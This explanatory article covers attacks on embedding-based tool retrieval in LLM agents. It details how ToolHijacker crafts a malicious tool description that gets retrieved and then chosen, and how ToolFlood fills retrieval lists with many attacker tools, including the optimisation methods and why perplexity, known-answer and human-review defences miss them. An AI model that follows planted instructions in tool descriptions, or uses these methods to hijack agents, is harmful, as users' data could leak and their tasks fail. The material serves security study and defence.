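# Attacks on embedding-based tool retrieval in LLM agents

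## How an agent finds tools by embedding search

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by calling tools, which are pieces of outside software such as a weather service, a calendar or a company database. The only information the model has about a tool is its metadata, which consists of the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its parameters. An agent with a handful of tools gives the model all of their metadata at the start. Thousands of tools have too much metadata for that, so a search component first selects the few whose metadata is closest to the request, and the model chooses among those. Attacks on tool retrieval target this search. The attacker publishes tools whose names and descriptions rank highly for other people's requests, which pushes legitimate tools out of the selection.

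Tool catalogues grew quickly after Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software, in November 2024. An MCP server is a package that offers one or more tools through this standard. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey that counted 17,845 MCP server projects on GitHub.

### Why the agent cannot read the whole catalogue

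A model reads text in tokens, each roughly a short word, and its context window limits how many it can take in at once. Tool definitions fill this window quickly. Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, counted 143 tokens for a single tool that searches GitHub repositories, more than 4,600 for the 26 tools on its server, and 248,100 for a collection of 2,797 tools from 308 servers, or about 89 per tool. At that rate, the 18,505 tools in Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' test environment, a simulated software company, would take up about 1.6 million tokens, not counting the agent's task. Of those tools, 16,837 are for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

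Loading many tools takes up context and can also make a model worse at choosing among them. According to *Tool search tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude's ability to pick the right tool degrades once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a decline only with a larger set, on a benchmark of 250 tasks and 65 MCP servers with 552 tools. Claude Sonnet 4 had a success rate of 62.3% with only the necessary servers loaded and 62.4% with more than 220 tools loaded, but 44.2% with the full set in context. The point where the decline begins evidently varies with the model and the tools, and the result at 220 tools doesn't show that a model could handle a catalogue of many thousands.

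### From request to tool call

The usual remedy is retrieval by embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts of similar meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. Two studies of attacks on tool choice, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, and Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, set out the pipeline in nearly the same way:

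1. The system embeds the metadata m of every tool in the catalogue and stores the vectors φ(m).
2. When a request q arrives, the system embeds it as well, which gives φ(q).
3. The retriever computes the cosine similarity between φ(q) and each stored vector, that is, the cosine of the angle between them: φ(q)·φ(m) / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(m)‖). Vectors that point the same way score 1, and lower scores mean less in common. Cosine distance is one minus this number, so a smaller distance means a closer match.
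4. The retriever sorts the catalogue by similarity and returns the k best tools, the retrieved list.
5. The selector, a language model, receives the request and the metadata of those k tools. It picks one and writes the arguments for the call, or it picks none and answers directly.
6. The agent runs the tool and adds the output to its context. If the task needs more work, the cycle starts again from step 2.

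Suppose a user asks whether the air in Lyon is clean enough for a run. The retriever returns k = 3 tools, and the catalogue holds four benign tools (ones no attacker controls) that could help.

| Tool | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | In the retrieved list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City air-quality index | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes, first |
| Pollution forecast | 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes, second |
| Weather report with smog warnings | 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes, third |
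| Readings from official monitoring stations | 0.45 | 0.55 | No |

The selector can compare the index, the forecast and the weather report. It cannot consider the station readings, although they might well be the best source for this question. Cosine similarity measures closeness of topic and wording, and step 3 does not test whether a tool is accurate or even works.

The fourth tool missed the list because three others scored higher, not because it fell short of a fixed standard. If somebody publishes a new tool with a similarity of 0.50, the weather report will drop off the list too, even though its own metadata hasn't changed. Three new tools above 0.55 would displace all the benign ones.

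### Retrieval and selection

The retriever does arithmetic on vectors, so it cannot detect that a description is boastful or suspicious. It does not follow commands hidden in the text, though the words of a command do shift the vector. The selector reads the descriptions, so persuasive wording or a planted instruction can change its choice. That choice also depends on the selector's own instructions. Shi and colleagues place the request and the k tool descriptions between a fixed opening and a fixed closing, and require the selector to name exactly one tool, so it has to choose even from a bad list. Jawad and Brunel allow it to decline.

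Because retrieval runs before selection, even a careful selector can reject a retrieved tool but needs another search to find one that was left out.

Some agents run further searches and write the queries themselves. In the simplest design, the user's request is the query, which works badly when the task and the tool share little vocabulary. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues give the example of a broken app whose repair requires a tool named list_managed_identities. When they used task descriptions as queries, the top 20 results contained only 16.2% of the tools the tasks required. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own queries as it worked, it found 44.9% of the required tools while retrieving 13.5 tools on average.

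Fei and colleagues have the model name the platform and the operation separately. Their retriever compares the platform with server descriptions and the operation with tool descriptions, then ranks tools by (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool), where each s is a cosine similarity. Repeated search can retrieve a tool like the monitoring stations after an earlier search misses it. It also requires an attacker to anticipate the model's phrasing, not just the user's.

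### Dense, lexical and hybrid ranking

Ranking by embeddings is called dense retrieval. The older alternative, lexical retrieval, looks for shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, raises a tool's score for each query word that occurs in its metadata. Words that are rare in the catalogue add more, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long texts from winning just because they are long. On the Lyon question, BM25 would favour a description that contains "air" and miss one that mentions only smog and particulates, while an embedding model would probably match both. Hybrid retrieval combines dense and lexical scores.

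Dense retrieval can also miss suitable tools. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to convert a YouTube video to MP3. The retriever can miss a YouTube downloader that would do the job because the tool's documentation refers to extracting audio tracks.

Not all commercial products rank tools by embeddings, which affects how far the published attacks apply to them. Anthropic's built-in tool search, for example, has two variants, neither of which uses embeddings. In one, Claude writes a regular expression (a text pattern) and the system looks for matches. In the other, Claude writes an ordinary-language query and the system ranks tools by BM25. Both variants search tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions, and return up to five tools by default. Developers who want embedding search have to supply a custom search tool, and Anthropic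 offers a worked example.

*Tool search*, OpenAI's equivalent page for developers, gives no ranking formula and does not mention embeddings. The model first receives the names and descriptions of groups of tools and selects the groups it needs. The system then loads the functions in those groups. OpenAI also offers a mode in which the developer's own application performs the lookup, using embeddings or any other method.

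GitHub's Copilot assistant can access hundreds of MCP tools in the code editor VS Code, and GitHub lists "embedding-guided tool routing" among the systems it built to narrow them down. The retrieval experiments by Lei, Mo, Fei, Esfandiarpoor and their colleagues all use embeddings too.

An attack built on distances in embedding space can therefore directly target embedding-based routers and custom search tools, but not Anthropic's built-in search. Lexical search is still not safe, because BM25 ranks the same text, which the tool's publisher wrote. Anthropic advises developers to include keywords in descriptions that match how users describe tasks, and an attacker could do the same.

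Both companies' hosted searches cover only tools that the developer has declared in the request, which is a more solid protection. A stranger's tool has to get into that set first, perhaps through an MCP server that the developer attached. The published attacks mostly assume that the agent's catalogue includes whatever appears on a public platform.

### What retrieval costs without an attacker

Even without an attack, retrieval mistakes can lower agents' success rates substantially. In one of the MCPVerse experiments, the model first generates descriptions of the MCP servers to retrieve. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeds these descriptions, and the retriever loads the five servers whose own descriptions are closest, along with all their tools. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus succeeded on 56.6% of tasks when Lei and colleagues supplied the right servers and on 39.8% when it had to retrieve them.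 GPT-5's success rate fell from 68.1% to 45.0%.

Most of the loss probably comes from servers that the retriever didn't return, rather than from irrelevant servers that it did. DeepSeek's model still scored 52.1% with 32 servers loaded at once, including every server the tasks needed.

Mo and colleagues varied the length of the list on their benchmark of 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or looking up news, and 527 tools on 70 servers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the success rate was 78.95% (75 tasks) at k = 5 and 64.21% (61 tasks) at k = 1. An exact McNemar test, which compares the two settings task by task, gives p = 0.02 for the difference. The drop occurred even though the agent could search several times per task (it averaged about three searches at k = 5).

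Raising k to 10 brought no gain, and a different embedding model made no significant difference (76.84%, p = 0.84). Mo and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the retriever, not the choice of k. Human annotators reviewed the failed runs of two Claude models and attributed nearly half of the failures to retrieval errors. Small differences may not be reliable, since another language model judged success and agreed with human judges only about four times in five.

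Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found smaller losses. Across six models, agents that had to search scored 8.4 points lower on average than agents that received the right tools, and GPT-5 lost only 2.13 points. They also examined cases where GPT-4.1 succeeded with the tools supplied but failed with search. In half of these failures, the agent found the right tools but then neglected the task's instructions.

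In another third, the agent found a tool that only seemed relevant and strayed from the task, for instance by posting in a channel when the task called for a direct message. This last habit is the worrying one for security, because an agent that settles for the first plausible tool will also accept one from an attacker.

### What the attacker controls, and how to measure success

In the basic attack, the attacker can only publish tools in a catalogue that the agent searches and write their metadata. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the embedding model, the value of k, the benign tools or the selector. In the main settings studied by Shi and colleagues and by Jawad and Brunel, the attacker also cannot query the target's retriever or read the benign tools' descriptions. The attacker therefore prepares the attack on shadow models, which are stand-ins run on the attacker's own account.

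The two studies differ in the injection budget B, the number of tools the attacker adds. Shi and colleagues need only one, while Jawad and Brunel assume up to hundreds, which they consider realistic for open registries where publishing requires little more than a free account. Once the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, the tool might leak the user's data or do nothing, leaving the task undone.

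Malicious metadata has two chances to take effect: as a vector when the retriever ranks the catalogue, and as text when the selector reads the list. Jawad and Brunel measure the two separately. For a query q, let D(q) be the number of the attacker's tools in the retrieved list. When D(q) = k the attacker holds every place, a state they call top-k domination. The domination rate (TDR) is the share of test queries Q for which this happens:

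TDR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[D(q) = k]

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test queries for which the selector picks one of the attacker's tools:

ASR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[the selector picks an attacker's tool for q]

Both sums run over the queries in Q, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker's tools fill the whole list for four of ten differently worded air-quality questions, again with k = 3, and take one or two places for three more. If the selector picks an attacker's tool for all four of the first group and for one of the second, TDR is 40% and ASR is 50%. ASR can exceed TDR because the selector may pick an attacker's tool from a list that also contains benign ones.

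Jawad and Brunel point out that ASR cannot be lower than TDR if the selector always picks a tool. If it declines to call any tool on two of the dominated queries, ASR falls to 30% while TDR stays at 40%. The attacker's tool never runs on those two queries, but the user still doesn't get the air-quality index because there was no benign tool on the selector's list.

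## ToolHijacker: one malicious tool aimed at one task

The ToolHijacker attack adds a single tool to the catalogue to target one kind of task, such as questions about air quality. Shi and colleagues released it in April 2025 and presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. They describe it as the first prompt injection attack on tool selection by an attacker with no access to the target. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads while working. ToolHijacker has to get past both the retriever and the selector with the same description, whereas some attacks, such as the one in *ToolTweak* (2025), concentrate on the selector's choice.

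The attacker knows the target task and the platform's format for tool documentation. The attacker has no access to the retriever or the benign tools' descriptions, and does not know how users word their requests, which retriever and selector the agent uses, or the value of k. Shi and colleagues call this a no-box setting. They name Hugging Face Hub, Apify and PulseMCP as places where the attacker could publish the tool.

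The attacker therefore tests the attack on shadow models first. A language model writes descriptions of imaginary competing tools and a few shadow queries, which are requests that someone with the target task might make. A shadow retriever and a shadow selector then process them as the real agent would. The test is useful only if the attack transfers, meaning that a malicious tool description selected in the test is also selected by the real agent.

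### A description in two parts

The attacker wants a description that the shadow selector picks for as many shadow queries as possible. Searching for one directly is difficult because most wording changes don't alter the selector's choice, so the attacker can't tell whether the text is improving. Shi and colleagues therefore split the description into two consecutive passages, R to get the tool retrieved and S to get it chosen. The attacker writes the tool's name by hand, optimises R, and then optimises S.

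For R, the goal is the highest average similarity to the shadow queries:

max over R of (1/m′) Σ Sim(f′(q′ᵢ), f′(R ⊕ S))

Here q′ᵢ is one of the m′ shadow queries (five in the main experiments), f′ is the shadow retriever's embedding, Sim is the similarity score and ⊕ joins two texts. S appears in the formula because the retriever embeds the whole description. S keeps its initial wording at this stage.

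Suppose a description has cosine similarities of 0.61, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.51 to five shadow questions about air quality, for an average of 0.56. If it also scored 0.56 on the real question about running in Lyon, it would rank above the city's air-quality index, which scores 0.55. But the formula doesn't include competing tools, so the attacker cannot see what score a place on the list requires and can only push the average as high as possible.

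The attack has two versions. In the gradient-free version, a language model reads the shadow queries and writes a general description of a tool that would answer them all. This takes one model call and does not require computing the average above. The method works because an accurate description of a tool is already close in meaning to the requests the tool can serve.

The gradient-based version starts from that description and edits it token by token. It chooses replacements using the shadow retriever's gradient, which indicates how changing a token would affect the similarity. The attacker needs a retriever whose parameters are available, and Shi and colleagues used Contriever, an open embedding model. Optimising R took about one minute on a graphics processor (GPU).

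The attacker also writes S differently in the two versions. In the gradient-free version, one language model proposes variants of a passage promoting the tool, and the attacker tests each variant on the shadow selector with every shadow query. The attacker keeps the best variants, gives the first model the results and repeats the process, using about 18 model calls in total. In the gradient-based version, the attacker edits tokens in S to raise the probability that the shadow selector outputs the malicious tool's name. This takes about eight GPU-hours.

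Shi and colleagues tested what each passage contributes on a single task, which was to find images of space. They used GPT-4o as the selector and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as the retriever. "Retrieved" is the share of test queries for which the retrieved list included the malicious tool, and "chosen" is the ASR.

| Description | Gradient-free: retrieved | Gradient-free: chosen | Gradient-based: retrieved | Gradient-based: chosen |
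|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and S | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| R only | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| S only | 65% | 63% | 99% | 16% |

With R alone, the tool was always retrieved, but GPT-4o almost never chose it. Even without R, the gradient-based S got the tool retrieved for 99% of queries, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the optimisation adding information about the task to S.

### Why the text transfers to another retriever

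Shi and colleagues say the attack transfers between embedding models because the models overlap. Developers train these models for the same purpose, so a description that one model places near a set of questions will probably be near them in another. The coordinates differ between models, but the attack only needs the description to be closer to the questions than most other tool descriptions are.

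On the space-image task, both versions of the attack put the malicious tool in the retrieved list for every test query with each of four retrievers: text-embedding-ada-002, Contriever, a Contriever variant trained further on search data, and a version of Sentence-BERT trained on tool retrieval. The number of shadow queries did not affect this result, and one was enough.

This is good evidence that a plain summary of the task works across different retrievers, but weaker evidence that text fitted to one retriever's gradients does. The gradient-free R, which isn't fitted to any retriever, already scored 100%, and the gradient-based version made only three rounds of edits to that same starting text. Two of the four retrievers are also Contriever or a close relative, so the test covers only two that are clearly different from the shadow model.

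Transfer between selectors is less reliable. Shi and colleagues ran the gradient-free attack with eight shadow selectors, and its average ASR across eight target selectors ranged from 94.75% to 99.50%. The gradient-based attack depended more on the choice of shadow. Its ASR against Llama 3 70B was 100% with Llama 3 8B as the shadow but only 34% with Llama 2 7B.

### Results on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two tool-use benchmarks. MetaTool has 199 benign tools taken from OpenAI's plugins, and ToolBench has 9,650 from RapidAPI, a marketplace for software interfaces. For each benchmark, they defined ten target tasks with 100 test queries each and set k to 5. The gradient-free tool was retrieved for 99.9% of queries on MetaTool and 96.1% on ToolBench, and the gradient-based tool for 100% and 97.8%.

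In their conference talk, Shi and colleagues compared ToolHijacker's attack success rate with that of earlier prompt injection attacks, with GPT-4o as the selector. The shadow selector was Llama 3.3 70B for the gradient-free version and Llama 3 8B for the gradient-based one.

| Attack | MetaTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bare command to choose the tool | 6.0% | 24.8% |
| False claim that the task is complete, then a command | 14.5% | 23.0% |
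| JudgeDeceiver | 30.2% | 26.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-free | 96.7% | 88.2% |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-based | 92.2% | 83.9% |

The first two rows are handwritten attacks. They do badly largely because a command to choose a tool has little to do with the user's question, so the retriever seldom returns it. JudgeDeceiver, an optimised attack on models that judge competing answers, does not address retrieval either. PoisonedRAG does, but it is designed to plant several texts in a knowledge base and make a model give a false answer.

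An earlier version of the experiments used seven tasks per benchmark and covered all eight selectors. The lowest ASR was 70.00%, for Claude 3 Haiku on ToolBench against the gradient-based version of the attack.

The selectors are Llama, Claude and GPT models from 2022 to 2024, so these rates may not hold for the models that run agents in 2026. The retrieval results probably depend less on how recent the model is, because the gradient-free R succeeds by being close in meaning to the question, and any embedding retriever is designed to rank such text highly.

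The test queries may also have been easier to attack than real ones. They did not overlap with the shadow queries, but Shi and colleagues used language models in preparing both sets, and real users are likely to write shorter and messier requests.

A larger catalogue offered slight protection, with the gradient-free ASR falling from 95.8% to 92.8% as ToolBench grew from 2,500 to 7,500 tools. The attack rarely affected other tasks. When Shi and colleagues tested the space-image tool on 900 queries from the other nine MetaTool tasks, the retriever returned the gradient-free version for 0.22% of them, and GPT-4o never chose it. Someone who tested the agent on unrelated tasks would be unlikely to notice the tool.

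### Defences that read the text

Shi and colleagues tested six automated defences, two of which retrain the selector. StruQ trains a model to separate its trusted prompt from outside data and to follow only the instructions in the prompt. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores an injected instruction. The gradient-free attack still had an ASR of 99.6% on MetaTool and 90.8% on ToolBench under StruQ, and 97.5% and 86.9% under SecAlign.

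Shi and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the descriptions, which they say contain no jarring or obvious instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the example of a finished S in their own talk, which is an explicit order to prefer the malicious tool for every request. Another likely reason is that a selector has to choose tools by their descriptions, so it can't ignore them as it might ignore a stray command in an email. A false claim to be the best tool for the job can influence the selector even if it doesn't obey commands.

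The other four defences try to detect malicious descriptions before the selector reads them. Known-answer detection places a description after an instruction to repeat a secret phrase, and flags the description if the model fails to repeat the phrase. DataSentinel is a version of this test with a specially trained detection model. Both look for text that pulls a model away from its assigned task. A description that only promotes a tool is unlikely to stop the model from repeating the phrase. Known-answer detection missed every malicious description, and DataSentinel missed at least 90% on each benchmark.

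Perplexity detection looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10; at 1/200 it would be 200. Shi and colleagues set the threshold using 100 benign descriptions, so that the detector would flag about 1% of them. A windowed version scores short runs of five or ten tokens separately, so that a garbled phrase does not disappear into the average of a long text.

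Both versions missed all the gradient-free descriptions, ten on each benchmark. A language model wrote these as ordinary sentences, so another language model assigns their tokens high probability. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a false claim can be as predictable as a true one. A strict threshold would also flag genuine tools, because their documentation is often clumsy (ToolBench has a tool called "Recipe_v2 - go").

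The windowed detector did somewhat better against token-by-token editing, which leaves odder text. It caught five of the ten gradient-based descriptions on MetaTool and two of the ten on ToolBench, where it also flagged 2.99% of the benign tools. The attacker limits this weakness by penalising high perplexity while optimising S. The penalty also helps against the selector, since the ASR on the space-image task fell from 95% to 5% without it. Shi and colleagues suspect that this is because GPT-4o treats nonsensical text as an anomaly.

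Human reviewers did little better than the detectors. Six participants reviewed sets of 200, 400 and 600 ToolBench tools, each containing seven malicious ones. They missed at least five of the seven in every set and wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 30.35% of the benign tools. These rates are rough because there were so few participants and malicious tools.

### One tool takes one place

None of these tests changed how the retriever ranks tools. StruQ and SecAlign alter only the selector, so the malicious tool reached the list equally often under both.

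However, a single malicious tool can take only one place in the retrieved list. At k = 5, the other four places go to other tools, so the attack displaces at most the fifth-ranked tool. ToolBench's air-quality task has eight suitable tools, so the selector would normally still receive several of them. ToolHijacker therefore depends on getting the selector to choose the malicious tool over benign ones in the same list. When the description contained only R, GPT-4o nearly always chose another tool, and a selector that resisted S could do the same.

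The exception is an agent that retrieves only one tool. At k = 1 on the space-image task, the gradient-free tool ranked first for 89% of queries, so it was the only tool retrieved for those queries.

Shi and colleagues also tried adding a second malicious tool, after weakening the attack by optimising S against one competing tool instead of four. The second tool raised the ASR by 24 points at k = 5, even though each tool promoted only itself. Two tools can fill only two of the five retrieved places, so an attacker who wants all five has to publish at least five tools that rank above every benign one. Jawad and Brunel take this approach with ToolFlood.

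## ToolFlood: how a set of tools fills the retrieved list

ToolFlood fills the retrieved list with many tools instead of relying on a single persuasive one. Each tool has an ordinary name and a plain, one-sentence description. It doesn't need a promotional passage like the one in ToolHijacker, because a selector that receives only the attacker's tools cannot choose a benign one. Jawad and Brunel relate ToolFlood to Sybil attacks, in which one party acts through many entries that look independent.

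The attacker picks a category of request, such as air quality, and works from a set of example queries. In the main experiments, each category had 150 generated queries, 100 for the attack and 50 for testing. The attacker can inject up to B tools but has no access to the retriever, so they measure distances with a shadow embedding model and have to guess k.

### The condition for top-k domination

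For a query q, let aⱼ(q) be the cosine distance to the j-th nearest of the attacker's tools, and bⱼ(q) the distance to the j-th nearest benign tool. Leaving ties aside, the attacker holds every place exactly when

aₖ(q) < b₁(q)

The attacker's tools fill all k places in the retrieved list when the k-th nearest of them is closer to the query than the nearest benign tool. Otherwise, the nearest benign tool gets a place.

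In the Lyon example, k is 3 and the benign tools lie at distances of 0.45, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.55. If an attacker adds one tool at 0.40, it takes first place and pushes out the weather report, but the selector still receives the air-quality index and the pollution forecast. If the attacker adds two more, at 0.42 and 0.44, the attacker's tools take all three places because they are all closer than the index at 0.45. If the tool at 0.44 were at 0.46 instead, the index would keep third place and the selector could still pick it.

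The same reasoning gives the condition for holding at least j places, aⱼ(q) < bₖ₋ⱼ₊₁(q). Each additional place requires another tool and a closer match. For the Lyon question, holding one place requires one tool closer than 0.51, holding two requires two tools closer than 0.48, and holding all three requires three tools closer than 0.45.

Adding benign tools to the catalogue makes the attack harder only if they are close to the query. Jawad and Brunel use a version of ToolBench with 11,759 benign tools, nearly all of which have no effect on whether an attacker can dominate the retrieved list for a question about air quality. One benign tool that closely matches the question is enough to prevent domination. For example, ToolBench has several tools for detecting disposable email addresses. When a test query asked whether an email belonged to a disposable domain, only one of the attack's 145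 tools reached the list of five, in third place.

### Why benign tools leave room

Across ten ToolBench tasks, Jawad and Brunel found that the average distance from a query to its nearest benign tool ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. In their main experiments, the attacker aims for a distance of 0.3 or less, which is closer than benign tools usually are.

Much of this gap probably arises because developers describe what a tool does, while users describe what they want. *FitText* (2026), a paper on tool retrieval, gives the example of a user who wants a refund for a cancelled flight and a tool whose description offers the current status of a flight. Requests can also be broader than any one tool. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) points out that a request to analyse a sales trend and write a summary report involves retrieving data, running statistics and drawing charts. A developer writes one description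 for every possible user, usually without seeing their requests, whereas a ToolFlood attacker starts from the requests.

*FitText* narrows the gap by having a language model describe the tool it needs and searching with that description. This should bring benign tools closer to the query. It might bring the attacker's tools closer too, since a language model also wrote their descriptions in response to requests, so the method isn't obviously a defence.

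It also helps the attacker that one tool can lie within a cosine distance of 0.3 of several queries, even when those queries are fairly far apart. The average distances between queries within a task are 0.48 to 0.69. A cosine distance of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two queries on opposite sides of a tool could be at right angles to each other and still both be that close to it.

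For a large group of queries, the calculation is short. If n vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise distance D, their mean has a squared length of 1 − D + D/n. The length of the mean is also the average cosine similarity between the vectors and its direction. For large n, the average distance from the queries to their central direction is therefore about

1 − √(1 − D)

The air-quality queries have D = 0.50, so the formula gives a central distance of 0.29. A tool whose description embedded exactly in the central direction would be much closer to a typical query than the queries are to each other. In the table below, the central distances come from this formula and the other figures come from Jawad and Brunel.

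| Task | Query to nearest benign tool | Between queries | Query to central direction | TDR with 30 attacker's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 72% |
| Email validation | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 30% |
| Financial insights | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 16% |
| Fitness plans | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 38% |
| Food and recipes | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Medical services | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 48% |
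| Movie discovery | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 44% |
| Music | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 48% |
| Route planning | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 26% |
| SMS communications | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 50% |

Jawad and Brunel expected tasks with more distant benign tools to be easier to flood. The correlation between that distance and TDR is 0.37, which is weak evidence with only ten tasks, as they acknowledge. TDR correlates more strongly, at about 0.8, with the margin between the benign distance and the central distance. This margin is widest for air quality, which had the highest TDR, and almost zero for financial insights, which had the lowest. But without those two tasks the correlation drops to about 0.2, so the margin is a poor predictor of TDR for the other eight tasks.

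The TDRs in this table average 41%, about half the rate the paper reports for 30 tools in another experiment. They are more useful for comparing tasks than for judging the attack's strength.

The central distance is above 0.3 for most of the tasks. In these tasks, a single general description would not be close enough to a typical query, so the attacker needs tools that each target a smaller group of similar queries.

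### Coverage at a threshold

The attacker cannot check the domination condition directly, because b₁(q) depends on a retriever and a catalogue that the attacker cannot see. ToolFlood replaces it with a fixed distance δ. A tool with metadata m covers a query q at threshold δ if the shadow model places them no farther apart than that:

Cover(q, m) = 1[d(φ̃(q), φ̃(m)) ≤ δ]

Here φ̃ is the shadow model's embedding and d is cosine distance. For a set M of attacker's tools, the coverage count N(q; M) is the number of tools in M that cover q. The attacker looks for the set that maximises

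Σ min{r, N(q; M)}, with at most B tools in M

The sum runs over the target queries. Each query has a quota of r covering tools, and any beyond that add nothing to the sum. Jawad and Brunel set r equal to k, so a query reaches its quota when it has enough covering tools to fill the whole list. Without the quota, the attacker could get a high total by covering a few easy queries with many tools and ignoring the rest.

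Covering a query with k tools guarantees domination only if the nearest benign tool is farther than δ from the query and the shadow model's distances match the retriever's. The attacker then holds every place in the retrieved list. If a benign tool also lies within δ, the outcome depends on which tools are closest to the query.

Domination can also happen without coverage. In the Lyon example, the attacker's three tools, at distances of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, fill the list even though all three would fail a threshold of 0.3. That threshold is stricter than the question requires, but the attacker can't know this.

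### Generating and selecting tools

ToolFlood first generates a large pool of candidate tools and then selects a small set from it.

To generate the pool, the attacker draws 20 of the 100 target queries at random and has GPT-4o-mini write ten tool names and descriptions relevant to all 20. Repeating this 1,000 times with new samples produces 10,000 candidates, which vary because each sample mixes the queries differently. A description written for one query may suit only that query, so the attacker writes for a group to encourage descriptions that lie between several queries in embedding space.

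The attacker then embeds the queries and the candidates with the shadow model and selects tools greedily:

1. Set the coverage count of every query to zero.
2. For each unused candidate, count the queries it covers that are still below their quota. This number is the candidate's gain.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gain to the set, and raise the count of each query it covers.
4. Drop any query that has reached its quota.
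5. Return to step 2, and stop when no queries remain, the set contains B tools or no candidate has a gain above zero.

Suppose the list has two places, so the quota is 2, and there are three target queries: whether the air is clean enough for a run (query 1), whether smog is a risk for someone with asthma (query 2) and whether to keep the windows shut (query 3). Candidate A covers queries 1 and 2, candidate B covers 2 and 3, and candidate C covers 1 and 3. All three start with a gain of 2, so the attacker can begin with any of them.

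| Tool added | Gain | Count for query 1 | Count for query 2 | Count for query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three shared tools are enough to give every query its quota of two. If each tool covered only one query, the attacker would need six. After the attacker adds B, another candidate that covered only the asthma question would have a gain of zero, because that question already has its two tools.

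At full scale, 100 queries with a quota of 5 each need 500 coverages. When Jawad and Brunel let the selection run on ToolBench until it covered all the target queries, it used 145 tools per task on average, so each tool contributed about 3.5 coverages.

The attack takes little money or computing time. ToolFlood estimates that about 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini cost roughly $0.25, and the selection took about ten minutes per benchmark on a laptop processor.

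### How close greedy selection comes to the best set

Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard because there are so many possible sets, but greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest total that any B tools from the pool could achieve. This guarantee holds when adding a tool never lowers the total and a tool's gain never grows as the set grows, a property called submodularity. ToolFlood's objective meets both conditions because a tool's gain is the number of queries it covers that are still below quota, and that number cannot increase as the attacker adds other tools.

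To prove the bound, let OPT be the best possible total with B tools, and suppose that greedy selection has reached a total of C. Adding all B tools of the best set would raise the total by at least OPT − C. Because a tool's gain never grows as others are added, the separate gains of those B tools sum to at least OPT − C, so at least one tool has a gain of at least (OPT − C)/B. Greedy selection picks a tool with at least that gain. Each step therefore reduces the gap OPT − C to at most 1 − 1/B of its previous size, and after B steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B × OPT, which is less than OPT/e.

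*Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (Barman, Fawzi and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same objective outside the context of AI agents and shows that a higher quota does not improve the greedy guarantee. If every tool exists in r identical copies, greedy selection can take all r copies of each tool it would have chosen once with a quota of 1, so it repeats the same mistakes r times.

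Their own algorithm first allows fractions of tools, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then rounds the fractions to whole tools. It guarantees at least 1 − rʳe⁻ʳ/r! of the optimum, or about 82% for r = 5. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (Fahrbach, Liaee and Zadimoghaddam, 2026) constructs cases where greedy selection reaches only 63% of the optimum while an algorithm of this type approaches 100%. An attacker could therefore choose tools with a better guarantee than ToolFlood's. It is unclear how much this would help in practice, because the 63% is a worst case and ToolFlood's pools may be far from it.

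The guarantee is only relative to other sets from the same pool, so it doesn't ensure good coverage if the candidates are poor. It also applies to total coverage, not to the number of queries that reach their quota. If each of 100 queries needed five covering tools and had three, the attacker would have 60% of the maximum total coverage, but no query would have reached its quota.

Jawad and Brunel describe the goal of the selection phase as maximising the number of queries that reach their quota, but that number is not submodular, so the 63% guarantee does not apply to it. With a quota of 2, for example, the first tool to cover a query adds nothing to the count and the second adds one, so the gain grows instead of shrinking.

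When the attack runs until it has covered every query, its greedy selection may use more tools than necessary. Barman and colleagues cite a known bound under which it uses at most 1 + ln n times the minimum number of tools for n queries. For 100 queries, the factor is 5.6.

### What the convergence theorem establishes

Greedy selection needs a pool with enough covering tools for every target query. Jawad and Brunel prove that, under two assumptions, the probability that the pool contains at least r covering tools for each target query approaches 1 as the number of generation rounds grows. The first assumption is that whenever a query is in the sample, each tool generated from that sample covers it with at least some positive probability p. The second is that these outcomes are independent once the sample is fixed.

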